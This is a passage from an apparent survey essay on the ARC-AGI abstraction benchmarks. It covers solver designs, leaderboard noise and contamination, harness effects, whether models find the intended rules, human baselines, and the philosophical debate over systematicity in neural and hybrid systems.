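Suppose the model has written 1, 2, 3, 3 as the start of the top row in the mirror task. It gives the next cell a 0.5 probability of being 1, which would continue the misleading shifted pattern, and a 0.4 probability of being 2, which is right. With a cut-off of 0.05, the search follows both possibilities. If every other cell is nearly certain, it finds two complete grids, with probabilities of about 0.5 and 0.4. It can never keep more than 20 grids, because each needs a probability of at least 0.05 and together they add up to at most 1.

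Suppose the wrong grid gets 0.1 and 0.2 in two transformed versions of the task, while the right grid gets 0.6 and 0.5. Multiplying across all three versions gives the wrong grid 0.01 and the right grid 0.12, so the ranking reverses. A correct rule should still hold when the task is rotated, but an error caused by the order in which the model writes the cells may not recur.

Comparing a model's answers across reoriented versions of a task partly makes up for the lack of a program to run on the demonstrations. But agreement between versions is weaker evidence than a program's exact match on the demonstrations, because a model can make the same mistake in every orientation.

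For 2025, the ARChitects switched to a masked-diffusion model, which starts with the output cells hidden and fills them in over several rounds rather than in order from first to last. This suits grids, where a cell near the top may depend on one near the bottom. According to Chollet and colleagues, the new system repeatedly refines its own answers and improved substantially on the previous one. It finished second with 16.53%.

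### NVARC

NVARC, the 2025 winner, built on the ARChitects' 2024 design and added far more training data. NVIDIA, which employs both members of the team, says they fine-tuned a model with four billion parameters. The training data consisted of invented puzzles and existing collections of ARC-like tasks, totalling 3.26 million samples including transformed copies.

The solver then trains on each hidden task with LoRA, which changes fewer numbers than ordinary training. Fully updating a weight matrix of 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns would change 16 million numbers. LoRA keeps that matrix fixed and trains two thinner matrices, whose product it adds to the original. NVARC makes the thin matrices 256 wide, so it would train about two million numbers in this example.

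ARC Prize describes the full entry as an ensemble that also includes parts based on the Tiny Recursive Model. The score is therefore evidence for direct prediction as a whole, with heavy use of generated tasks, rather than for test-time training alone.

### Small networks trained from scratch

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which won the 2025 paper prize, has seven million parameters, less than a five-hundredth as many as NVARC's main network. TRM stores a draft answer and a separate set of working values. In each round, the network updates the working values several times, using the puzzle, the draft and the current values, and then uses them to revise the draft. After at most 16 rounds, the draft becomes the answer.

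TRM can therefore improve an answer gradually, much as a language model revises a program. But it gets no error message or mismatched grid to work from, so it has to learn during training which drafts need changing and how.

CompressARC, a compression method by Liao and Gu, fits a new network to each puzzle and is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. Its training objective is the sum of the information given to the network as input and the information needed to correct its output grids, the same trade-off as in the description-length formula from the second section. As this sum falls, the network should find regularities that let it produce the known grids with less information. The solver then reads off the network's prediction for the missing grid.

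CompressARC makes small changes to continuous weights instead of choosing between branches in a search over discrete programs. It is still slow, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on one consumer graphics card. At that rate, four such cards would need 20 hours to run 240 tasks.

These networks scored much lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. TRM fell from 45% to about 8%, CompressARC from 20% to 4%, and the small transformer in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* from 44% to 7%. According to Faisal, a model with 76 million parameters reached 35.69% on the Kaggle leaderboard in 2026, which is higher than NVARC's score. That model has about one-fiftieth as many parameters as NVARC's main network.

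Faisal says that developers trained this model from scratch but doesn't describe its data or method. The model therefore couldn't have absorbed discussions of ARC from ordinary web text. Its developers could still have trained it on millions of puzzles that resemble the hidden ones, so its size is weak evidence of how much training produced the score.

### What hidden tasks rule out

A developer can't look up the answers to private tasks or write a routine for a particular one, so a high private score is much better evidence of generalisation than Confluence Labs' 97.9% on public tasks. Wind's search, for example, did only half as well on the private tasks as on the public evaluation tasks.

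Semi-private tasks protect against leakage nearly as well as fully private ones when contest entries run offline, because the developers see only a score. The protection is weaker when commercial models are tested, but a risk of leakage isn't evidence that any company trained on the tasks.

With only 120 tasks, luck also affects the score. A solver that could solve 91.25% of similar tasks in the long run would usually score between 86% and 96% on a random set of 120. The gap between Chen's 91.25% and Frieder's 87.22% is small compared with that range, and the two scores come from different sets.

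A team can also benefit from luck by submitting repeatedly. Nguyen and Trinh found that scores from identical versions of one solver had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of five runs should beat the average by about 2.3 points. In one of their sets of five runs, the average was 33.06 and the best was 34.86. Faisal counts 98,208 entries from 8,466 teams across the two 2026 Kaggle contests, so the top leaderboard scores probably include some good luck.

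The final private test removes much of this advantage, because teams can't choose their entries by looking at private scores. NVARC scored 27.64% on the leaderboard and 24.03% on the private set. Choosing entries by their leaderboard scores may explain part of the drop, but a difference of that size between two sets of 120 tasks could easily arise by chance.

### Training on similar tasks

A model can still learn the style and common parts of hidden tasks from public ones. ARC Prize found a sign of this when it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test represents every grid as digits and mentions neither ARC nor colours, yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

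Those are the colours that ARC's usual display assigns to 3 and 6. A model that assigned the ten ARC colours to the ten digits at random would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right, and would first need to know which ten colours to use. The model had almost certainly learned about ARC during training and recognised the format from the digits alone.

A model could learn the ARC colour scheme without seeing a hidden task, because many public web pages and programs display ARC grids. ARC Prize takes a model's knowledge of the colours as evidence that training data contain a lot of ARC material. It also argues that the scores reflect real progress, because reasoning models can adapt to tasks further from their training data than earlier models could.

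Nguyen and Trinh's experiments give some idea of how much similar tasks can help. They continued training NVARC's released model on 1,920 records of real ARC tasks, and its average semi-private score rose from 28.96 to 31.72. When they trained on those records plus 95,993 tasks from their own generator, the score was 28.61.

The generated tasks had verified answers and distinct rules, but they didn't look much like ARC. The output had the same shape as the input in 10% of their pairs, compared with 70% in the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, and their typical input grid had about twice as many cells. A small collection by ARC's creators was therefore more useful than a large one in another style, as one would expect if public and hidden tasks share design habits that a model can learn. However, the difference was modest compared with the variation between runs.

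Some researchers also see contamination in the large drop between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Moghe and Chin list Pang's library-building solver at 77.1% and 26.0%, and ARC Prize's list has several newer models with similar drops. ARC-AGI-2 tasks often combine several rules, so one would expect mistakes to multiply. The third column of numbers shows what would happen if every ARC-AGI-2 task were as hard as three separate ARC-AGI-1 tasks that a solver had to get right in succession:

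| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-1 score cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam 1.0 | 74.0% | 23.5% | 40.5% |
| Pang | 77.1% | 26.0% | 45.8% |
| Inkling | 79.5% | 36.5% | 50.2% |
| Berman, 2025 | 79.6% | 29.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5% | 42.4% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 95.6% |

Compounding errors could account for much of each drop, and for all of GPT-6.2's. The weaker systems still do worse than simple compounding predicts. The rest of their drop could come from familiarity with ARC-AGI-1, or from interactions between rules that make a combined task harder than its parts. The drop is consistent with contamination but doesn't prove it.

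### Harness effects on ARC-AGI-3

For a while, the interactive games could distinguish between models when the static puzzles no longer could. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, but 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3. By November, GPT-6.2 had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though this score depends on its harness.

ARC Prize's standard harness is meant to treat all companies' models alike. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it lets a model carry forward notes that the model chooses to keep. A provider adapter instead lets the model carry its reasoning state from one move to the next. Faisal gives scores for both:

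| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, so the choice of harness also changes which model comes first. The standard score is useful for comparing models under the same conditions, while the adapter score is closer to what a company's full system can do. The adapter's effect suggests that some failures came from losing track of earlier reasoning rather than being unable to work out the rules.

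Other harnesses have had even larger effects. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against recorded moves and plans with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games without this harness and 95.35% with it.

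Much of that gain may come from memory, access to code and repeated attempts rather than from the program. In Rodionov's comparison, the same model did about as well when its agent only had to keep a written description. Zeng and colleagues also reran games that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result, which raises the total.

Contest entries face tighter limits. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. Frieder's best entry scored 75.56 on the contest leaderboard, using one graphics processor for nine hours. Frieder's agents save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files so they can continue after the model's context fills up. They don't update any weights on the test games.

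### Why the leaderboard can't identify the cause

A high score can come from a better proposal model, a better search, more relevant training data or more computation. Each leaderboard entry combines all four, and teams often change several at once.

Scores can vary widely even when the underlying model stays the same. In ARC Prize's tests, Qwen3.8-27B scored 22.8% at its low reasoning setting and 42.4% at its highest. Under the contest's time limit, Nguyen and Trinh raised its score from 26.81 to 44.03. They fine-tuned it on 1,036 of its own successful reasoning records, but most of the gain came from how they ran it. For example, they gave every test input a long first attempt before giving any input a second.

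Their best result was 56.67, using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and a tool that checks programs. Frieder's team reached 87.22 with a model of the same name and the same four processors and twelve-hour limit. The two papers give different sizes for the model, 125 billion and 176 billion parameters, so the versions may differ. Frieder's team also used several agents per task, a refiner, different compression and further training. Any of these differences, or their interaction, could explain the 30-point gap.

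A model with no outside search can still try out rules as it reasons, and the amount of reasoning varies widely. ARC Prize reports that Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens on one ARC-AGI-1 task, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 on the same task. Dividing the leaderboard into program search and direct prediction would misclassify this kind of search as direct prediction.

To separate the causes, a team has to run each version several times, changing only one component between versions. With a standard deviation of 1.94 points between runs, it would need about eight runs of each version for a two-point difference to pass the usual 5% significance test. At up to twelve hours a run, a single comparison could take eight days of computing. Teams competing for the top-score prizes have little reason to run these comparisons, because the prizes depend on the total score, not on an explanation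 of it.

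## Whether solvers find the intended rule, and how people compare

Leaderboards count correct grids, but a solver can get a correct grid from the wrong rule. In the mirror task from the first section, the misleading program `hstack(x, colshift(x))` failed only because the test grid had three columns. If the test input had been [[8,9],[6,2]], the program would have output the correct grid, [[8,9,9,8],[6,2,2,6]], and the solver would have received full credit.

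An unintended rule is less likely to pass when a task has more test inputs. A rule that works on 80% of inputs has an 80% chance of passing a task with one test input, 51% with three and 11% with ten. Researchers can also check for unintended rules by asking a solver to state its rule, or by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the symbols that stand for the colours.

### One concept in many tasks

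In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) worried that ARC might be too hard to be a useful research tool. They wrote easier tasks for 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", with ten tasks per concept and three test inputs per task. A solver that can apply a concept should solve most of that concept's tasks, while one that relies on a coincidence in a single task should fail the others.

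*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023) found that GPT-4 did much worse than people on this test. GPT-4V, which took the grids as images, did substantially worse than the text-only version. By 2025 the gap in text scores had closed. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 got 77% of the test grids right in one attempt, compared with 73% for people.

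### The rules that models state

Beger and colleagues tested whether the models had found the intended rules, in a study that first appeared as *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all 480 ConceptARC test grids, once as text, with digits for colours, and once as images. Each model had to return a rule in plain English along with its output grid.

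The researchers then labelled each rule by hand as intended, unintended but consistent with the demonstrations, or wrong because it didn't fit them. Four annotators independently labelled the same 192 rules, and pairs of annotators agreed on an average of 85% of them. The human rules came from participants in the 2023 study, who had worked from images.

One task requires removing the top and bottom objects. Claude stated that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two, which fit the demonstrations but failed on the test. In another task, the answer is the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude's rule was to return the second smallest of the least frequent numbers, which happened to give the right answer.

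The table shows the results when the models could run Python. The last column also counts cases where a model gave the intended rule but the wrong grid.

| Solver | Input | Correct grids | Of those: intended rule | Of those: unintended rule | Of those: wrong rule | Intended rule, all 480 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Text | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Text | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 57.5% |
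| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Text | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 46.0% |
| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 23.5% |
| People | Images | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | Unknown |

When given the tasks as text, o3 and Claude stated the intended rule equally often, but o3 got 99 more grids right. About half of that lead came from applying intended rules more accurately, and the rest came almost entirely from unintended or wrong rules that happened to produce the right grid. o3's grid was right 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule and 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fit the demonstrations. A test with one input per task would therefore fail to detect more than half of these unintended rules.

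When given images, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Accuracy therefore overstated o3's grasp of the rules with text inputs and understated it with images.

People probably found the intended rule more often, but by how much is uncertain. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify 19% of the human rules behind correct grids. Of the human rules they could classify, 91% were the intended ones. If all the unclassified rules were unintended or wrong, the human share of such rules would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. People also saw only colours, so they had no colour numbers to sort by.

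A stated rule might not be the one the model used. In the cases the researchers checked, the rule matched the output grid more than 90% of the time, even when the grid was wrong. But when each model repeated 48 test inputs three times, its rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases.

In a program search, the program is the rule, so there is no doubt which rule produced the answer. Case and Danger advertise that a person can read AlexNot's reasoning in full. Researchers can also run a program on any number of new grids. But a readable program can still be the wrong rule, and the programming language affects which mistakes are possible. A DSL can treat colours as labels with no order, which would rule out Gemini's way of breaking ties, whereas a Python program can sort the cells because they are ordinary integers.

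Beger and colleagues also tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, relied on the digits. They replaced each digit with a symbol, such as an exclamation mark for 0, and left the puzzles otherwise unchanged. The model's average score fell from 79% to 65% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, and from 23% to 15% on the ARC-AGI-2 ones. They conclude that the model had overfitted to the usual format. Language models may also find rows of punctuation harder to process, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

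### Ten test inputs per task

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with more inputs per task. Their generator builds each task by combining a grid layout, a way of selecting objects, and an action, so it can produce any number of examples of the same rule. They made 100 new tasks for each of the 16 concepts, with three demonstrations and ten test inputs per task, and reviewed every task by hand.

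The best of eight open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten test inputs in 93% of tasks, but all ten in only 23%. It did best on finding the centre of something (83%) and worst on counting (33%), judging whether things are the same or different (36%) and ordering objects (40%).

The model may have found the right rule in more than 23% of the tasks. A model that always found the right rule but made an error in 13.5% of its grids would get all ten correct in only 23% of tasks. A program, by contrast, runs the same way on every input, so if it fails on even one of the ten grids, the program is wrong.

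Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small vision network from scratch on the demonstrations. With three demonstrations per task, it solved all ten test inputs in 2% of tasks; with 24, it did so in 58%, far more than any of the reasoning models. Three examples were apparently too few for this network to learn the intended rule, even though human reviewers had judged them sufficient.

The researchers then examined Qwen3.5-27B's internal activity after it had processed the demonstrations. They compared each task with one that used the same type of action, such as recolouring or moving, and one that used a different type. At the layer where this pattern was clearest, the task with the same type of action had the more similar activity 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The figure fell only to 72% when they compared tasks that looked alike. The model therefore seems to represent types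 of action in a way that carries over between tasks, but the study didn't test whether it uses these representations to produce its answers.

The older concern still applies to these models, since many of their successes don't extend to other inputs for the same task. Neither study examined the rules used by the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which score above 95% on ARC-AGI-2. Such models can't be using many unintended rules that fail the test, but the o3 results suggest that some could be using ones that pass.

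### Seeing the grid and finding the rule

A solver that could have found the rule can still fail because it misreads the grid. In the image tests by Beger and colleagues, visual errors affected 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's. The models often got the grid size wrong.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, tried to separate describing the images from working out the rule. A model first describes each image in words without seeing the others, so it can't work out the rule by comparing them. It then gets the whole puzzle with the descriptions added.

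The puzzles came from three sets similar to ARC. Mini-ARC has smaller grids than ARC. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver has to identify which drawings share a concept, and in ACRE, which objects make a board light up.

| Puzzles | Model that describes | Model that solves | Images only | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8% | 20% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 62% | 73% |
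| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 34.5% |
| ACRE | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | 22% | 82.5% |

The last row shows that LLaVA-1.5, the weaker model, improved from 22% to 82.5% when GPT-4o described the images for it. GPT-4o scored 93% on its own, so most of the difference between the two models on these puzzles came from perception.

The evidence is weaker for puzzles like ARC. GPT-4o still failed on 80% of Mini-ARC tasks when it had its own descriptions. Wang and colleagues attribute about 80% of failures to perception, but they assigned each failure to the earliest mistake, so a misread grid could hide a later reasoning error. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC tasks, mistakes in finding the rule rose from 4 to 9 once the descriptions had removed some of the visual errors.

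These models are also old, and most ARC solvers get exact digits instead of images. Digits remove the risk of misreading a colour but can make shapes harder to recognise. In text, the cells of a vertical line are far apart because the rest of each row comes between them. Wang and colleagues point out that people would also find ARC much harder in this form.

*ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) introduced the small vision network that Mondorf and colleagues later retrained. The network is designed around the two-dimensional layout of the grid. It places each grid on a larger canvas, at varying positions and scales, and processes it in small square patches. After test-time training on the demonstrations, it predicts the output as an image. With 18 million parameters and no pretraining on text, it solved 54.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation tasks.

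A version without the visual features scored about 27%, so their built-in assumptions about space doubled the score. An ensemble of networks reached 60.4%. Even with the visual features, the single network scored only 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles.

Program searchers usually avoid the perception problem because a programmer has already defined what an object is in their languages, for example as touching cells of one colour. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* notes that recognising an object in ARC can depend on context. A red square touching a blue one may count as one object in one task and two in another. A searcher with a fixed definition can't find the intended rule when that definition is wrong for the task, however good its guide is. Favole and colleagues' evolutionary solver partly avoids this problem by searching over ways of dividing the grid as well as over programs.

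As *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) points out, program induction depends on substantial knowledge that people build into the domain-specific language (DSL). A high score from a DSL-based solver is therefore weak evidence that the solver could handle unfamiliar kinds of object.

### How often people succeed

Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and flexible*, gave 95 online workers ten tasks each from a set of 40. The workers did well, but the researchers had taken the tasks from the easier training set and left out those with large output grids. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 people on all 800 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, with about ten people per task. For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in person. Participants earned $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved.

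| Study | People | Tasks | Average accuracy | Tasks that someone solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 95 | 40 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks | 83.8% in three attempts | 100% |
| LeGris and colleagues | 783 | 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks | 76.2% in three attempts | 98.8% |
| LeGris and colleagues | 946 | 400 ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks | 64.2% in three attempts | 98.8% |
| Chollet and colleagues | 407 | ARC-AGI-2 | 66% of attempted test inputs | 100%, by at least two people |

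The last two columns measure different things. If ten people each have a 50% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9%. If each has a 20% chance, it is still 89%. Nearly every task can therefore be solved by someone even if the average person fails a third of them.

The 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2 also results from how the developers chose the tasks. They kept a task only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test inputs within two attempts. Between two and ten people tried each remaining task. Hu and colleagues list 100% as the "best human" score, but it is the combined result of the whole panel, whose members attempted about 33 test inputs each on average.

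Some individuals come close to the panel figures. Chollet and colleagues report that two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every task. But 17% of the H-ARC participants who worked on evaluation tasks solved none. A quarter of all participants on those tasks dropped out early, so the true average could be anywhere from 56% to 69%, depending on how they would have done.

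The best AI scores on ARC-AGI-2 are now above 90%, well above the average for people in these studies. They are below the panel's 100%, but that comparison is between one system and the best of several people. Hu and colleagues base their claim to match average human performance on the 60.2% that people scored on the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks in two attempts.

Estimates of human solving time also conflict. The ARC-AGI-2 paper reports an average of 2.7 minutes per task, roughly half the figure in *ARC-AGI-3*. For ARC-AGI-1, Johnson and colleagues measured about three minutes per task, and LeGris and colleagues measured more than four minutes per attempt on the training tasks and more than six on the evaluation tasks. These times include drawing the answer, and the studies used different software and participants. The measurements don't support the tenfold difference between ARC-AGI-1 and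 ARC-AGI-2 that *ARC-AGI-3* gives.

### How people describe and build their answers

A person's correct grid doesn't prove that they found the intended rule either. Acquaviva, Pu and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating Natural Programs to Humans and Machines*, had people pass their rules on to others. A describer saw a task's demonstrations and wrote instructions, and a builder then had to produce the output for a test input from the instructions alone.

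The 323 participants managed this at least once for 354 of the 400 training tasks (88%). In individual attempts, describers could solve the task themselves about 75% of the time, and builders produced the right grid about half the time. Describers could also read earlier descriptions that had passed the first check, so the 88% partly reflects people improving on each other's work.

The instructions were quite unlike DSL programs. The successful ones contained 642 different words, whereas the largest DSL in Ouellette's 2024 study has 98 primitives, though this is only a rough comparison because words and primitives aren't equivalent. About half the phrases mentioned objects. Steps to carry out were no more common than remarks about what to look for or ways to check the result. Acquaviva and colleagues suggest that describers expected their instructions to be ambiguous and added these remarks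 to help the builder interpret them correctly. Programs don't need these additions because each primitive has exactly one meaning, but the programmer has to supply every concept in advance.

Johnson and colleagues also collected descriptions, and some participants invented new concepts for a single task, such as calling the cell beside a box its "tail". Accuracy was lower on tasks with longer descriptions. This may be because people, like many program-search systems, find short rules more easily, though people may also write more when they are unsure.

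*ARCTraj* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,672 recordings of the steps people took while building answers to the 400 ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. The paper gives the number of participants as about 100 in one place and more than 300 in another. Excluding cell selection, 38% of the recorded actions moved or changed whole objects, compared with 1% in H-ARC. But the ARCTraj software had buttons for moving, rotating and flipping objects, so the difference reflects the tools more than how people think.

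The recordings also show different people passing through the same intermediate grids. In ARCTraj, 44% of the grids appeared in more than one recording, compared with 11% in H-ARC, where people mostly edited cells. Kim and colleagues propose training solvers on these steps. Such training might suit a search with execution guidance, which has to estimate whether an unfinished grid is a useful step towards the answer.

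### Different mistakes

LeGris and colleagues compared people's wrong answers with those of two solvers from 2024. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which predicted grids directly and attempted only 150 of the evaluation tasks. The other was Greenblatt's solver, in which GPT-4o writes thousands of Python programs.

| Solver | Correct on first attempt | Correct within two attempts | Wrong answers with the wrong grid size | Wrong answers that copied a given grid |
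|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 47.8% | 60.2% | 26.5% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 20.7% | 10.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o writing programs | 38.5% | 42.0% | 8.3% | 3.5% |

People's wrong answers were more often the wrong size or a copy of a grid on the screen. Some of these probably came from people who had given up, since workers could submit anything and move on. People also gained more from a second attempt, which LeGris and colleagues take as a sign that people are better at correcting themselves. However, people learned that their first answer was wrong before they tried again, while the program-writing solver chose its answers by a vote, without that feedback.

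In wrong answers of the right size, about 19% of cells were wrong, both for people and for each of the two solvers. Human and machine wrong answers differed from each other in about 25% of cells. LeGris and colleagues conclude that people and machines make substantially different errors, but it is hard to tell whether 25% is unusual without the same figure for pairs of people.

Johnson and colleagues give a clearer example involving a hand-written DSL. In one task, the solver has to line up red and yellow objects with a blue one. People who got it wrong usually kept the shapes and colours intact but misplaced an object in one direction. Wind's brute-force search stretched some of the shapes badly, and one appeared to wrap around the edge of the grid. People's errors suggest that they had part of the rule, while the search found programs that fit the demonstrations without preserving the objects.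 Wind's search solved 57.5% of the 40 tasks in that study.

Language models seem to have a different weakness, which is copying most of a grid accurately. In ConceptARC's counting tasks, where the answer is often a single short row, o3 scored 80% when given the grids as text, and people scored 61%. In the noise-removal tasks, where the solver has to reproduce almost the whole grid, o3 scored 47% and people scored 89%. A program searcher shouldn't have trouble with this, because a program can copy unchanged cells perfectly, but it still has to find a rule that separates the noise from the objects.

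People also tolerate mistakes in the puzzles. A few ARC-AGI-2 demonstrations originally contained wrong cells, and Chollet and colleagues report that participants ignored these errors. A search that requires every demonstration to match exactly would have rejected the intended rule.

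## Whether these hybrids reason systematically

A person who can flip a grid and then shift it can normally also shift it and then flip it. Philosophers call this kind of connection between abilities systematicity.

The term "systematic" comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument about the human mind, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They illustrate it with language. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", whereas someone memorising a phrase book can learn any line without learning the others. They argue that thought is systematic too, and are willing to bet that this holds for animals. It would be strange to find an animal that could learn to choose the picture where a square is larger than a triangle, but never the one where the triangle is larger.

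They explain this by proposing that minds build thoughts out of reusable parts. The two thoughts about John and the girl have the same parts in different positions, so a mind that can form one can form the other. Each part also has to mean roughly the same thing wherever it occurs. This isn't true of idioms, where knowing the words "kicked" and "bucket" doesn't help anyone understand "kicked the bucket".

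Fodor and Pylyshyn call systems that work this way classical, and contrast them with connectionist systems, which are networks of simple units with adjustable connections. In the networks they consider, a single unit can stand for a whole thought, so a network could have a unit for "John loves the girl" but none for "the girl loves John". A designer could include both units, but Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that a theory of mind has to supply a mechanism that guarantees that a mind has both.

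Their requirement is stricter than what an ARC score measures, since a solver may get most new combinations right and still lack a mechanism that connects one to another.

### The connectionist replies

One reply is that a network can represent structure by spreading it over many units. Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, describes a general method, the tensor product. It multiplies a list of numbers for each thing by a list for its role, then adds the results. Suppose John is (1, 0), the girl is (0, 1), the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of loved one is (0, 1):

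```
John loves the girl    John ⊗ lover + girl ⊗ loved   =  [[1,0],[0,1]]
The girl loves John    girl ⊗ lover + John ⊗ loved   =  [[0,1],[1,0]]
```

Adding the numbers for John and the girl without their roles would give (1, 1) both times, so the network couldn't tell who loves whom. With the roles included, multiplying the first grid of numbers by the list for "lover" gives back (1, 0), which represents John. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, point to the many attempts to build structured representations in networks and conclude that structure can't be the main point of disagreement.

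Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that the 1988 argument would apply even to networks that implement a classical computer, which everyone agrees are possible. He also gives a counterexample in which one network compressed sentences such as "John loves Michael" and "Michael is loved by John" into 13 numbers each. A second network learned to turn the numbers for an active sentence into those for its passive version, without first unpacking the sentence into words. It trained on 75 of the 125 possible pairs and got the other 50 right.

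The test was easier than the perfect score suggests. The compressing network had trained on all 250 sentences, including the test sentences. With 75 pairs in the training set, every name had almost certainly appeared in every position, so the experiment tested new combinations of familiar words in familiar positions.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin had already objected in 1990 that a theory should explain why minds have to be systematic, not just show that a network can be. They argued that someone could wire a network to link "John loves the girl" with an unrelated sentence just as easily as they could wire a systematic one. Chalmers answers that a brain with different wiring might not be systematic either. He says the important question is whether normal development reliably produces the right wiring, and he accepts that connectionists had no account of this.

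Training takes the place of development in an artificial network. Lake and Baroni, and separately Mondorf and colleagues, trained small networks on constantly changing rules. Their results are evidence that some kinds of training fairly reliably produce systematic reasoning, at least for narrow sets of tasks.

Philosophers didn't settle the dispute. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* accepts that the 1988 argument fails but holds that its conclusion survives the counterexamples. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) finds it generally unclear whether the networks of the time had met the challenge. Phillips and Halford treat the dispute as a question of degree. They cite psychological data as strong support for the claim that people generalise by structure. They report that two widely used kinds of network did so less than people, and that tensor networks overcame this limitation.

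McLaughlin's *Systematicity redux* presents the challenge as a dilemma. A network that can't explain systematicity is an inadequate theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a classical system isn't an alternative to the classical theory. Neural-guided program search avoids the dilemma because its designers openly combine a network with a classical system.

### The case for hybrids

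The argument that such a solver reasons systematically goes roughly like this:

1. The solver answers by running an explicit program.
2. The parts of a program work the same way in every combination.
3. The search can find combinations that the solver hasn't met before.
4. The solver therefore reasons systematically.

Alford and colleagues nearly make this argument. They say that networks can learn new concepts from examples, but that these concepts lack the internal structure needed to combine them in other tasks. Functions that a system learns by compressing its earlier programs can be combined and extended naturally, and Alford and colleagues consider this kind of learning essential to human-like reasoning.

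Their symmetry experiment supports the claim about programs, since the system built later solutions from operations it had extracted from earlier ones. The experiment didn't include a network for comparison. Later results from Lake and Baroni and from Mondorf and colleagues count against the claim that networks can't combine what they learn.

### What counts as a program

Some researchers use "program" very broadly. Chollet and colleagues describe test-time training as fitting a network's weights until they represent a program for the task, and say one can interpret a model's written reasoning as a program in natural language. Nearly every recent ARC solver runs a program in this sense. But no rule guarantees that a group of weights will do the same job in a different network, or that a model will carry out an English phrase the same way each time.

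The argument for hybrids therefore depends on the narrower meaning, code that an interpreter executes exactly. GridCoder and AlexNot fit that description. Frieder's system fits it only partly, because its refiner can change a grid after the programs have run.

### Parts that people chose

In a DSL, `hflip` reverses a grid wherever it appears in a program. Python is a little less consistent, because `+` joins the lists [1,2] and [2,1] into [1,2,2,1] but adds NumPy arrays of the same numbers cell by cell, giving [3,3]. This is much like an ambiguous English word such as "chicken", which can mean an animal or a food. Fodor and Pylyshyn discuss that example and don't count such words as exceptions to their principle. Python's parts still combine predictably, because every value has a definite type when the program runs, and the type determines what `+` does.

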